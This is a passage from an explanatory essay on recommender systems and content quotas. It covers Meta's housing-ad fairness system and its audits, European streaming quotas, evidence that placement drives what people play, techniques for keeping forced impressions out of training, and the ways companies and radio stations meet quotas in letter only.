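The sum runs over the sexes, or over four racial and ethnic categories. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but women get 60% of the impressions, the variance is 10%, which is the share of all impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

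Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta staff, explain how the system works. Advertisements compete in an auction for each place on a user's screen, and the system multiplies the advertiser's bid on housing advertisements:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

A controller determines when to change the multiplier. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user, which another model has learned from clicks on advertisements, and data on which groups the advertisement has so far reached too much or too little. The inputs do not include the user's sex or race. During training, the controller is rewarded for raising bids that lead to impressions for under-served groups and penalised when the impressions go to over-served ones. Over many batches of results, it learns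 which kinds of users to favour. This can work only because people's online behaviour is correlated with their sex and race.

The system adjusts bids crudely, using two fixed multipliers instead of the gradual changes made by the controller described above. One multiplier raises the bid and is large enough to have put a housing advertisement at the top of the auction in about 40% of past cases. The other lowers the bid and would have put the advertisement at the bottom in about 85% of cases. Separate controllers handle sex and race, and the system raises the bid only if both signal an increase.

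Users state their own sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race by combining census statistics on surnames and postal areas. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2023) told the court that Meta may use these estimates only for aggregate measurements, with protections against identifying anyone. The software therefore adds up the estimates for a batch of impressions, adds random noise to the totals, and discards the batch. The noise matters most for small campaigns. An error of ten impressions changes a group's share by more than three percentage points for an advertisement with 300 impressions, but by only a tenth of a point for one with 10,000.

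In a two-week live test, the version that only raised bids reduced the number of advertisements with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids reduced it by 76% and 54%. In simulations, that version had achieved reductions of 92% and 68%, so Meta's simulator overestimated the effect. The results cover compliance but include no figures for the cost to Meta or its advertisers.

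### The thresholds and the reviewer's results

The settlement requires only some housing advertisements to closely match their eligible audiences. In January 2023 the parties agreed on coverage targets, the percentages of housing advertisements that must have a variance of at most 10% or 5% in each four-month period. The Justice Department let Meta reach them in stages, with the full targets due by the end of that year. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the targets and results were as follows.

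| Measure | First target | First result | Full target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Similar targets apply to advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. The parties agreed on the numbers after Meta had built the system, and figures as odd as 91.7% seem to reflect what the system could achieve rather than a principle about how much discrimination is acceptable.

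The first results come from the June 2023 report by Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid as independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. The later results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse recalculated every percentage and got the same figures as Meta. This confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying totals, which Meta supplied and Guidehouse could not check against individual records.

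Guidehouse's other tests are more informative. It ran the measurements on an artificial dataset and found that the results were sensitive to how confident the race estimate had to be before Meta assigned someone to a group. It accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% as standard practice. In the real data, some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than Meta had requested, and the calculations left out some impressions because the user's sex or postal area was unknown. Guidehouse calculated that even together these gaps could not have changed the verdict. Meta had exceeded the targets by 3.4 to 8 percentage points.

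### What outside tests found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's cooperation. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, and declared one of each pair to be about housing, which switches the system on. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20.

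The system reduced the gaps. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. This makes the system look better, because it assumes that the average result was correct. Comparing the audiences directly avoids this problem. The hair product advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% with it.

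However, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the system was on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. Researchers call this leveling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining. The two versions ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so differences in competition may have affected individual pairs, but they are less likely to explain a pattern across 36 pairs. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so at least part of the loss came from Meta's design rather than the legal target.

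Their other criticisms concern the settlement itself, which counts impressions rather than people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance for sex is zero. The settlement also counts every advertisement equally, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. Using a sample of political advertisements, the researchers calculated that a company allowed to leave out 19% of its campaigns could exclude 79% of all impressions by choosing the largest ones. They do not show that Meta did this, but the reviewer's published percentages were not enough to rule it out.

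Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on this research, adds that a fair target should not depend on past delivery. Meta's target does, because Meta calculates the eligible share from all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous thirty days. If there are equal numbers of eligible men and women but women saw 60% of those advertisements, the target for women is 60%. This method reflects the fact that people who use Facebook more have more chances to see any advertisement, but it also means that Meta's earlier decisions help set the target for its later ones.

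According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta launched the system for housing in early 2023. It later extended the system voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit, but the voluntary version appears to be much weaker. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement to be about jobs or credit, the audience was still 55–60% Black. The test covered one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal thresholds made a difference.

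When the parties agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether the settlement ended on schedule or whether Meta kept the system running. The department's case page dates from January 2025 and lists no reviewer's report after December 2024. If the settlement did end, Meta no longer has to meet the thresholds, but it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

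### How a cultural quota differs

Meta's system changes the audience for a given advertisement, while a cultural quota changes the mix of works a given viewer sees. The housing target therefore sets no minimum number of impressions, and Meta could meet it while showing everybody fewer housing advertisements. Doing the same with French films would not satisfy an exposure quota, because their share of the page rises only if they are displayed more or other works are displayed less.

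Every housing advertisement also comes with its own benchmark, the audience the advertiser was willing to reach. Films have no such benchmark, because nobody can say what share of screens in Leipzig would show French films under an unbiased recommender. Legislators therefore have to pick a number and defend it politically.

In other respects, a streaming service has the easier task. It needs labels for works, not people, so it doesn't have to guess anyone's race or add noise to its counts. Once it has a reliable list of qualifying works, it can calculate their exact share of each page as it builds the page. Meta's controller met its targets even though it had to work with late, noisy estimates.

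A streaming quota affects different people than Meta's ad system does. Meta's system adjusts bids, so much of the cost went to advertisers, who pay by the impression and cannot see the adjustment. A film in a subscription catalogue usually has no bid to adjust. A quota instead lowers predicted engagement, which affects viewers first and the service later if they cancel.

The settlement's terms also let up to 19% of the larger housing advertisements exceed a variance of 10% for race. The French decree applies "at any time" and makes no such allowance. A service using a controller in France would also need a hard constraint to catch the pages where the bonus was too small.

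## How viewers respond and what the model learns from it

A service can fill three in ten places with European works and still find that hardly anyone plays them. The service also records how viewers respond to each work it shows them, and later trains its recommender on those records. If a quota puts the shipyard film on the Leipzig viewer's page and she scrolls past it, her response may affect who sees the film next month.

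### Catalogue shares and viewing shares

Edmery, Ene and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Trends 2026*, the European Audiovisual Observatory's yearbook, that European works make up 32% of the entries in video catalogues but only 25% of viewing time on subscription services. Most of this gap comes from comparing two different mixtures, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that Europeans don't much want the works the quota puts in front of them.

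The 32% covers free, rental and subscription services in 25 countries in June 2025. The 25% covers Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine countries in 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (SVOD is subscription video on demand). Films also make up 84% of catalogue entries but 22% of viewing time, which goes mostly to series. The European share is higher among films than among series.

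*Promotion of European works*, a presentation by Grece and Tran for the Observatory, compares films with films and series with series, using catalogues from June 2024 and viewing from January to September 2024. European films were 32% of the films in catalogues and had 32% of film viewing. European series were 23% of the series in catalogues and had 24% of series viewing. Combining these figures according to the mix of films and series gives European works about 31% of catalogues and 26% of viewing. This five-point gap appears even though European films and series are each viewed about in proportion to their share of catalogues.

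There is a real gap, but it is between national works and works from other EU countries.

| Origin | Films: catalogue | Films: viewing | Series: catalogue | Series: viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 57% | 53% | 62% |
| Viewer's own EU country | 7% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| Other EU countries | 16% | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Rest of Europe | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
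| Rest of the world | 17% | 12% | 24% | 14% |

A French film in Germany belongs to the table's third row, which underperforms. Edmery and colleagues suggest that services add such works to meet their quotas and that it is then hard to find a matching audience for them. They also found that EU works as a whole had a smaller share of viewing than of the catalogue in seven of the nine countries, all but Poland and Spain. The table's averages may not show this if the countries with the most viewing hours also watch the most national work.

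These figures depend on the method used. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, reported that an earlier edition of the viewing study put the European share at 30% and called European works underconsumed. Edmery and colleagues describe the EU share as fairly stable since 2020, so the lower figure may reflect a change in the data more than a change in taste. Catalogue shares are also measured in titles, while viewing shares are measured in hours. Grece and Tran point out that many international series have more episodes than European ones, so each season can add more viewing hours.

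The larger problem is that none of these figures includes exposure. An 11% share of viewing would mean that films from other EU countries did very well when shown if they got 5% of impressions, but that viewers were passing them over if they got 30%. So we can't tell from the catalogue gap whether more exposure would lead to more viewing.

### What a better place is worth

Services promote works they expect to succeed, so a simple comparison of promoted and unpromoted works exaggerates the effect of promotion. To avoid this, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, looked for cases where a song's promotion changed but its appeal did not. They applied four methods to data combining the contents of Spotify's playlists with its published daily streams for the top 200 songs in each country.

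The first method compared a song's streams just before and just after a big playlist added or dropped it. Being on Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers and which Spotify's editors choose by hand, raised a song's eventual streams by almost 20 million, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs on the list. The Global Top 50 is automatic and contains the previous day's most-streamed songs, so the researchers could compare songs that barely made the list with songs that barely missed it. Inclusion added about 3 million streams, or 3.3% of the average total. Today's Top Hits therefore produced roughly one extra stream per follower, and the Global Top 50 about a quarter of one.

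New songs have no earlier streams to compare, so for these Aguiar and Waldfogel used New Music Friday, a weekly playlist with a separate version for each country. The same song can rank high in one country and low in another. Editors tend to favour domestic music, and large countries produce more of it, so foreign songs rank lower on those countries' lists for reasons unrelated to their quality. The fourth method used only this part of the variation in rank. Ranking first on the American list added about 14 million streams.

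This is strong evidence that placement changes what people hear, but placement under a quota would probably have a smaller effect. Spotify tries songs on small playlists before promoting them to the big ones, so Today's Top Hits contains songs that have already passed several tests. A playlist also plays automatically, so some of the extra streams come from people who just let the next song play. The Leipzig viewer has to choose the shipyard film and then watch it for two hours.

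Spotify has also shifted exposure toward a whole category of music, though no law required it to. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) reports that the share of Spotify's new-music promotion that went to independent labels rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Placement again had a large causal effect on streams, and the researchers think the shift helps explain why the major labels' share of royalties reportedly fell. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's gave new independent songs more promotion than their later success warranted, much as a quota might.

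Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2025) studied Netflix's Top 10 lists in *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing*. They combined Netflix's American catalogue from 2016 to 2025 with viewing records from tens of millions of smart TVs, and used visits to a title's Wikipedia page to measure its popularity outside Netflix. Among titles of similar popularity, Netflix's own were considerably more likely to appear in the Top 10. This advantage was about as large as the influence of popularity itself, and it was strongest for series.

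They then matched titles that entered the Top 10 with similar ones that did not, and compared how viewing changed in the two groups. Entering the list increased later viewing, and more so for Netflix's own titles. This result depends on the quality of the matching, because a title usually enters a Top 10 when its audience is already growing. In the 2026 version, Leung, Qi and Strumpf also report that the effect was weaker on devices with a lot of earlier Netflix viewing. Their explanation is that good personal recommendations partly substitute for a general list. A fixed row of French films might likewise have the most effect on new subscribers, for whom the recommender has the least data.

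Netflix has run an experiment much like a quota. Zielnicki and colleagues randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, replaced some of each group's recommendations with titles from a chosen category. The categories were based on features such as language, film versus series, and scripted versus unscripted. They did this to test a model of viewers' choices rather than to measure the benefit to any language. The model predicted fairly well which titles gained and lost viewing (a correlation of 0.86).

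The same model gives a rough estimate that if Netflix replaced all its recommendations with random titles, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day would fall by 16%. The researchers think the true loss would be larger, because users would stop trusting the page. A quota that changes a few places per page, and lets the ranker choose what goes in them, should reduce viewing much less.

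When a service changes what it shows, what people watch also changes by less. In the 60-day Netflix experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that better algorithms reduced the concentration of recommendations on a few titles by 5.7% on a standard index, but the concentration of plays by only 1.2%. People can search, resume what they were watching, or ignore the page.

### YouTube's warning

YouTube went further and argued that forced promotion would harm the promoted works. In a 2022 post about Bill C-11, which became Canada's Online Streaming Act, YouTube warned that videos promoted in Canada "could fall to the bottom of the list for global audiences". The argument has four steps:

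1. A rule makes YouTube show a Canadian video to people who have shown no interest in anything like it.
2. Many of them skip it, dislike it or leave partway through.
3. The recommender treats these reactions as signs that the video is poor or irrelevant.
4. Recommendations abroad draw on the same signals, so foreign viewers see the video less.

The last step matters because, according to Jeanette Patell of YouTube, 90% of Canadian creators' views come from outside Canada. She gave the figure to a Senate committee, Global News reported.

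Suppose a Canadian fiddle teacher's video gets 10,000 impressions a month, 1,000 in Canada and 9,000 abroad, with a 5% click rate in both places. That is 500 clicks, 450 of them from abroad. A rule then adds 6,000 impressions to uninterested Canadians, who click 0.5% of the time, for 30 more clicks. The video's overall click rate falls to 530 out of 16,000, or 3.3%. If a rival video has a rate of 4%, a recommender that keeps one worldwide rate per video now ranks the rival higher everywhere, although foreign viewers like the fiddle lesson as much as before. If the video loses half its foreign impressions as a result, it loses 225 clicks abroad after gaining 30 at home. About 2,900 added impressions would be enough to lower the video's rate below the rival's.

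The mechanism is therefore possible, but YouTube's only evidence that it would happen was its own description of its system. The post contains no experiment, no data on earlier promotions and no estimate of how far a video might fall. The 90% figure shows how much creators could lose, but not whether Canadian skips would reduce foreign recommendations. YouTube is better placed than anyone to know, and it could have tested the claim by promoting a random selection of videos in one country and tracking their recommendations in others.

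The single worldwide rate is the weakest part of this argument, because large recommenders make a separate prediction for each user. If the model has data showing that the people who skipped the fiddle lesson mostly watch hockey, it can learn that hockey fans don't want fiddle lessons, which is true and harmless. The damage is greatest where the model's inputs don't distinguish the two audiences, or where they include a video's overall click rate. YouTube's engineers have also described a retrieval model that learns from videos users clicked, so an ignored impression may do little harm at that stage.

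Spotify made a similar argument. Nathan Wiszniak, who handled its relations with Canadian artists and labels, told the senators that interfering with recommendations could create negative feedback for the recommended songs. Spotify's later playlist test suggests that this negative feedback can be small. When its researchers used a self-adjusting bonus to steer playlists toward chosen tracks, skips rose by only 0.16%. But they chose tracks that suited the listener reasonably well, and the increase in exposure was modest.

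Some senators doubted that promotion would go against viewers' wishes. René Cormier said that after he played the Quebec singer Ariane Moffatt, YouTube recommended music in English. Patell replied that Cormier should teach the system what he was looking for. If Cormier's experience is common, some mandated impressions would go to people who already wanted the music.

### Keeping forced impressions from doing harm

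Engineers have several ways to stop the fiddle teacher's video from falling behind its rival at 4%. The table shows the click rate a simple recommender would estimate under each.

| What the service does with the extra 6,000 impressions | Estimated rate in Canada | Estimated rate abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in one worldwide rate | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Excludes them from training | 5.0% | 5.0% |
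| Keeps a separate rate for Canada | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Shows them to receptive viewers (4.5% click), with one worldwide rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The simplest option is to mark each impression that exists only because of the rule and leave it out of the training data. To identify these impressions, the service has to record what the page would have contained without the rule. In the earlier example of a ten-place row, one of the three qualifying works would have appeared without the rule, so marking all three would discard good data. The service must also drop both clicks and skips. If it kept the 30 clicks but ignored the 6,000 displays, the video's click rate would rise to 5.3%, and a rule meant only to guarantee display would also inflate the video's ranking.

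Excluding views of promoted videos from the training data means the recommender learns nothing when those videos lead viewers to discover that they like fiddle music. Exclusion also doesn't remove all of the rule's influence, because watching a promoted video changes a viewer's history, which the recommender uses to choose the next video.

A separate estimate for each country protects the foreign audience, which was YouTube's main concern. But the video's Canadian rate drops to 1.1%, so Canadians who would enjoy it may now see it only where the rule requires. Small countries also generate so little data that a model trained only on Estonian viewing would have almost none for most films. A better compromise is to train on all countries together and give the model the viewer's country as an input, so it can learn local differences when there is enough evidence for them.

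YouTube warned only about the harm from pooling viewers' responses across countries. But if skips by Canadian viewers lower a video's ranking in Brazil, their enthusiasm should raise it.

Finding receptive viewers helps most because it prevents bad reactions. Extra impressions with a click rate above 4% can't pull the video's average below 4%. At Netflix, targeting accounted for far more of the effect of recommendations than display alone, which supports this approach. But receptive viewers run out. A quota averaged across all users lets the service stop at that point, while a quota on every page forces it to show the video to hockey fans too. YouTube's warning is therefore a fairly good argument against per-page quotas, but a much weaker one against quotas in general.

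### Inverse-propensity weighting

A service can give impressions different weights, a middle course between counting them all equally and discarding the forced ones. The usual method is inverse-propensity weighting. An impression's propensity is the probability that the service would show that work to that viewer. Each recorded response is divided by its propensity, so responses from viewers who were unlikely to be shown the work count for more.

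Suppose a service has 1,000 fans of French cinema, 10% of whom would play the shipyard film if they saw it, and 9,000 other viewers, 1% of whom would. If everyone saw it, there would be 100 + 90 = 190 plays, a rate of 1.9%. But the recommender shows it to 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The first group plays it 80 times from 800 impressions and the second 9 times from 900, so the raw rate is 89 out of 1,700, or 5.2%. This far overestimates the rate for all viewers, because fans of French cinema are over-represented among those shown the film.

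For each of *N* viewers, let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the service showed the film and 0 if it did not, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the viewer played it and 0 otherwise, and let *p*ᵢ be the propensity. The corrected estimate is

estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *o*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

Each play by a French-cinema lover counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 plays, and each play by another viewer counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The total is 100 + 90 = 190, which gives the correct estimate of 1.9%.

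The same idea can remove the effect of a quota. The service weights each impression by the probability of showing the work without the rule, divided by the probability of showing it with the rule. If the rule doubles a viewer's chance of seeing a film from 10% to 20%, each impression gets a weight of one half. An impression that would have happened anyway keeps a weight of about 1, and one that could happen only because of the rule gets a weight of 0, which is the same as excluding it.

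The method requires the service to record propensities correctly, which is difficult because they depend on retrieval, ranking, page layout and how far the viewer scrolls. An error at any stage affects the weight.

Small propensities cause a different problem. If a viewer had one chance in a thousand of being shown the film and then played it, that play counts as 1,000 plays and, in the example, would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this. With a cap of 100, the play would raise the estimate by only one point, but the estimate would be too low on average.

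Weighting can't help when the propensity is zero, because there are no responses to weight. A recommender that always shows the ten highest-scoring works gives every other work a propensity of zero. A hard quota can do the same to other qualifying works if the service always fills the required places with the same three films. Some randomness solves this with little loss in score. In the ten-place example, the third qualifying work scored 0.08 and the one left out scored 0.05. Swapping them on one visit in ten would lower the row's score by 0.003 on average and give the excluded film a propensity of 10%.

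Netflix already uses related techniques. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random exploration in its recommendations to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing taste. Aridor and colleagues describe how Netflix engineers also reweight training examples by what the user did, such as playing or rating a title. These weights reflect the value of the response rather than the probability that the title was displayed, but they show that adjusting training weights is routine at a large service. A service that let forced impressions damage a work's ranking would therefore be choosing to do so.

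### When forced exposure is useful data

A quota could also correct a mistake in the recommender's predictions. The shipyard film may have a low score because the service has rarely shown it. Suppose its true play rate is 1.5%. After 20 impressions, there is a 74% chance that nobody has played it, which would make it look like a failure. After 200 impressions, the chance of no plays is about 5%. After 2,000, the service can expect about 30 plays, and its estimate will usually be within half a percentage point of the true rate.

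Recommenders particularly need such data for European titles, which make up 46% of the individual titles available in the EU but only 32% of catalogue entries, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*. American works account for 33% of titles and 48% of entries. The average American title therefore appears in about twice as many catalogues as the average European title, which gives recommenders more chances to learn from viewers' reactions to it.

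Aridor and colleagues explain popularity bias with a simple model in which the recommender tries to identify each user's favourite title and recommends a hit when it has too little evidence. Some users who would have preferred a less popular title are shown the hit instead and watch nothing. Better algorithms reduce these errors by learning more from the same data, and a quota can also help by producing more data, but only if the promoted film is shown to some of the people who might like it. If a French drama is shown only to crime fans, even two thousand impressions will provide very little information about people who love French drama.

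*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a platform can recommend a popular type of item or a niche type that some users would enjoy more. Ranking by expected engagement shows everyone the popular type, so the platform never learns which users prefer the niche one. An alternative policy first shows each user one item of each type, then adapts to their response. This can reduce engagement but substantially increase how much users benefit from the service.

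But more exposure doesn't always correct a mistaken preference. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who encounters products together and can't be sure which one she enjoyed. A pleasant surprise from an underrated product may also raise her opinion of one she already overrated. For instance, if a service always plays an unfamiliar Quebec song between two famous hits, the listener may credit the hits for enjoyment that came from the song. How a service combines works can therefore matter as much as how often it shows them.

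The recent live evidence comes from exploration a company chose to do. In August 2026 Spotify described GLIDE, a podcast recommender that uses a listener's current situation as well as established habits. In tests on millions of users, listening outside people's habits rose by as much as 5.4%, and people discovered up to 14.3% more new shows (Salvador, 2026, *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*). Aguiar and colleagues found that Spotify used its growing set of playlists to test and discover proportionately more independent songs. In both cases, Spotify decided what to try and could drop whatever failed. A legal quota limits a service's freedom to drop failures, so the service loses more by exploring, but slow starters get longer to find an audience.

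### Accurate predictions and narrow tastes

The discussion so far has treated the viewer's taste as fixed, so the recommender has only had to discover it. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarizes a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in which taste depends on what people have already heard or watched. People enjoy a style more when they are somewhat familiar with it, but tire of it when it becomes too familiar.

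In an invented example, a listener rates an unfamiliar style 2 out of 10 at first, 8 after twenty hearings and 4 after sixty, while her usual music stays at 5. A recommender that tests the new style five times will get low ratings and drop it. It correctly predicts that she would dislike the sixth song, but it deprives her of a style she would have come to prefer.

Knight, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, identifies two ways this can happen. A platform may understand how tastes develop but judge its experiments over weeks or months, even though a taste can take years to form. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations. In the second case, it can reach what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. The recommender shows what is familiar, people choose from what they see, and those choices confirm its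 predictions. The platform can't detect the error from its data, because the data include no viewers who had time to get used to the alternative.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that, in the model, this recommender eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between two poor choices, playing a good item until the listener is tired of it and then a weak one just long enough to confirm that it is weak, without ever learning that the listener would enjoy the good item again after a break. Knight checked the results with 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate random error in the predictions improved long-term satisfaction because the recommender tried unfamiliar items and played favourites less often, but too much error made things worse.

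The model has no human participants, and its conclusion depends on the assumed relation between familiarity and enjoyment. Some evidence from Netflix suggests the opposite. The algorithmic improvements that Aridor and colleagues studied increased the number of different titles each user played by 1.2%. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would make viewing 37.5% more concentrated. Better prediction has apparently broadened what Netflix's users watch, at least compared with older software. But the experiment lasted 60 days, and the comparison with the older algorithm used 35 days of viewing. Neither could detect a taste that takes five years to develop, or one that never develops because the service stopped showing the films.

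Knight recommends longer evaluation periods and deliberate exploration, which a service could adopt without favouring any country's works. A cultural quota adds exploration only within the group the law selects, though a Japanese film or an American documentary may be just as unfamiliar to the Leipzig viewer as a French one. A quota also stays in force long after an ordinary product test would have ended, so it could give her several years to acquire a taste for French drama. But she could also tire of it if the service filled the required places with the same few titles every month.

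## Meeting the quota without serving its purpose

In the early 2010s, some French radio stations met three-quarters of their quota for songs in French with only ten songs. The law set a share of all songs played but no minimum number of different ones, so stations could repeat the same ten.

A company that would rather show other content has an incentive to look for the easiest way to meet the quota. The table sorts these methods by who uses them and how good the evidence is.

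| Method | Who acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cheap titles that few people will see | Company and its suppliers | Researchers observed the titles but inferred the motive |
| Shrinking the total that the share is based on | Company | Strong for radio, only a calculation for video |
| Using hours with few listeners | Company | Strong for radio |
| Repeating a few works | Company | Strong for radio |
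| Choosing works that barely fit the definition | Company and its suppliers | Mostly anecdotes |
| Keeping qualifying works in a separate row | Company | The rows exist, but figures on their use are missing |
| Finding an unintended way to comply through training | Recommender | No case found |

The evidence is best for radio because everyone hears the same broadcast and anyone can record it.

### Filling the count

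A catalogue quota counts titles, so a service can meet it with very cheap ones. Iordache, García Leiva and Raats (2025), in *Close Contact for Context*, followed new European titles on Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and Apple TV+. In October 2023 they listed the European works each service added in Spain and Belgium, then checked its landing page for them twice a week. They used new accounts and never watched anything, to limit personalization. In November 2024 they tracked five to fifteen recent European titles on each service in Spain for four weeks.

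Between 15% and 37% of the titles added in October 2023 were European, depending on the service and the country. The researchers often found independent European titles, licensed from outside producers, that never appeared on the interface. On one day, for example, Disney+ added nine short films from various European countries, each 10 to 20 minutes long. Almost all the European titles the researchers found on the landing pages carried an "Original" label. Every service promoted only its originals and exclusives in the banner at the top of the page.

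The nine shorts together run for three hours at most, but if a regulator counts them like other films, they add nine titles to the European total. *Return to Las Sabinas*, a Spanish melodrama that Disney+ commissioned, has seventy 45-minute episodes, more than 52 hours in all, but as a single season it would count once. The shorts would do far more for the quota, even though Disney+ invested heavily in the series and at one point gave it a whole row.

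Disney+ had 2,542 titles in Spain at the time. Its European share was 14% in 2022, and its partial exemption required 15% for 2023. In a catalogue of that size, about 30 more European titles would close the gap, and a few batches of shorts could supply them.

This makes the motive plausible but doesn't prove it. Iordache and colleagues believe that services typically buy such works in cheap packages to meet the quota, but they had no contracts or prices, and they acknowledge they tended to guess at intentions. A new account is also a poor test of how a service treats a film with a small audience, since the service may recommend a Danish short to someone who watches shorts. The screenshots covered only about the first 15 to 18 titles in each row.

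The search tools are harder to defend. In October 2023, Prime Video and Disney+ generally found a work only if the user typed its exact title in the language the service had listed it in. Someone in Leipzig could have searched for the shipyard film by its German title and found nothing. Both tools had improved a year later.

Iordache and colleagues compare the shorts to the "quota quickies" with which broadcasters met European quotas in the 1990s. The term comes from British cinema, where a 1927 law required cinemas and distributors to handle a share of British films. Critics accused American distributors of financing cheap ones just to comply. Parliament later added minimum costs. Under the *Cinematograph Films Act 1948*, a film could count toward a cinema's quota only if its labour costs were at least ten shillings per foot, or about £2,700 for an hour of film. The cinema also had to show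 the whole film at least once between five and ten in the evening.

A minimum cost keeps out the worst quickies, but also good films made on very little money. The shipyard film, a first feature without famous actors, could easily be one of them.

### Shrinking the total

A service can also raise its European share by removing non-European titles. In June 2022 the research firm Ampere Analysis found that 27% of Netflix's titles in the United Kingdom and Ireland were European. Netflix could reach 30% in Britain by adding 408 European titles or by removing 953 non-European ones, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix Euro content tops 30%* (2022).

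For a catalogue of *N* titles with a European share *s* and a required share *q*,

titles to add = *N*(*q* − *s*) / (1 − *q*)

titles to remove = *N*(*q* − *s*) / *q*

If the share was exactly 27%, Ampere's figures imply a catalogue of about 9,520 titles, of which 2,570 were European. Adding 408 European titles (2,978 out of 9,928) or removing 953 non-European ones (2,570 out of 8,567) would raise the share to 30%.

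To meet a 30% quota by removing titles, a service has to drop 2.3 non-European titles for every European one it would otherwise add. Removal may still be cheaper, because the service has to pay for each new title but can let the licences of its least-watched titles run out. Viewers would then lose a tenth of the catalogue, and European producers would gain nothing. Higher quotas make removal more attractive. Under a 60% quota like the French one, a service would have to remove only two titles for every three it would otherwise add.

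There is no sign that Netflix did this. Ampere attributed the rise in Netflix's European share to heavy investment outside the United States. In December 2021, 16 of the 27 Netflix markets it analysed were below 30%. By June 2022, nearly all the major markets had reached 30%.

Canadian radio stations, however, have for years used montages to reduce the total against which their quota is measured. At least 65% of the popular songs with vocals that a French-language station plays each week must be in French, and at least 55% on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The rule counts "selections", and a montage, which is a series of excerpts played without interruption, counts as one selection however many songs it contains.

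Suppose a station plays 50 songs in French and 50 in English. If it joins 30 of the English songs into six montages of five, the montages and the 20 remaining songs count as 26 English selections. The French share rises from 50% to 66%, and the station meets the quota without playing any more songs in French.

The CRTC (2011) examined a week of broadcasts by CKOI, a Montreal station owned by Cogeco. It found 101 montages, which filled 17.9% of the airtime. They averaged over 13 minutes, and each counted as one English selection. Cogeco replied that the rules did not limit the length of montages, and that the regulator should change its policy if it wanted a stricter rule. The CRTC concluded that Cogeco had circumvented the quota, and limited montages on CKOI to 10% of airtime, below the 14% the broadcasters had proposed.

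The loophole came from the CRTC's 1998 definition of montages. According to Fagstein's *CRTC limits musical montages on French radio stations* (2011), the CRTC wrote that definition to close an earlier loophole, in which stations played short clips of French songs and counted each clip separately.

The limit did not end the practice. ADISQ (2021), the association of Quebec's record industry, recorded a full week of two stations and found that montages filled 8.8% of the airtime on one and 10.7% on the other. It estimated that the montages raised the French share by 7 to 9 points over the week and by 10 to 15 points at peak times. By its count, both stations missed their quotas even with the montages, but it said it could not tell how the owners did their calculations. ADISQ is an interested party because it wants stricter rules.

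In its *Revised Commercial Radio Policy* (2022), the CRTC agreed that montages "effectively circumvented" the quotas. It planned to count each excerpt separately, but saw that stations could avoid this by using 59-second excerpts, since a selection had to last at least a minute. It therefore proposed to drop the minimum length for excerpts. ADISQ had already warned that counting excerpts separately might bring back the pre-1998 trick of using montages of short French clips.

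The CRTC then postponed the changes because Parliament was amending the Broadcasting Act. In November 2025, Simon Claus told a parliamentary committee that montages were still a workaround and that the 65% quota actually amounted to about 55%, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The broadcasters were also unhappy with the delay, since they wanted lighter rules. *What's the CRTC even doing?* (Cridland, 2026) quotes the president of Stingray Radio complaining that "absolutely nothing has happened" in the year since he had asked the CRTC for reform.

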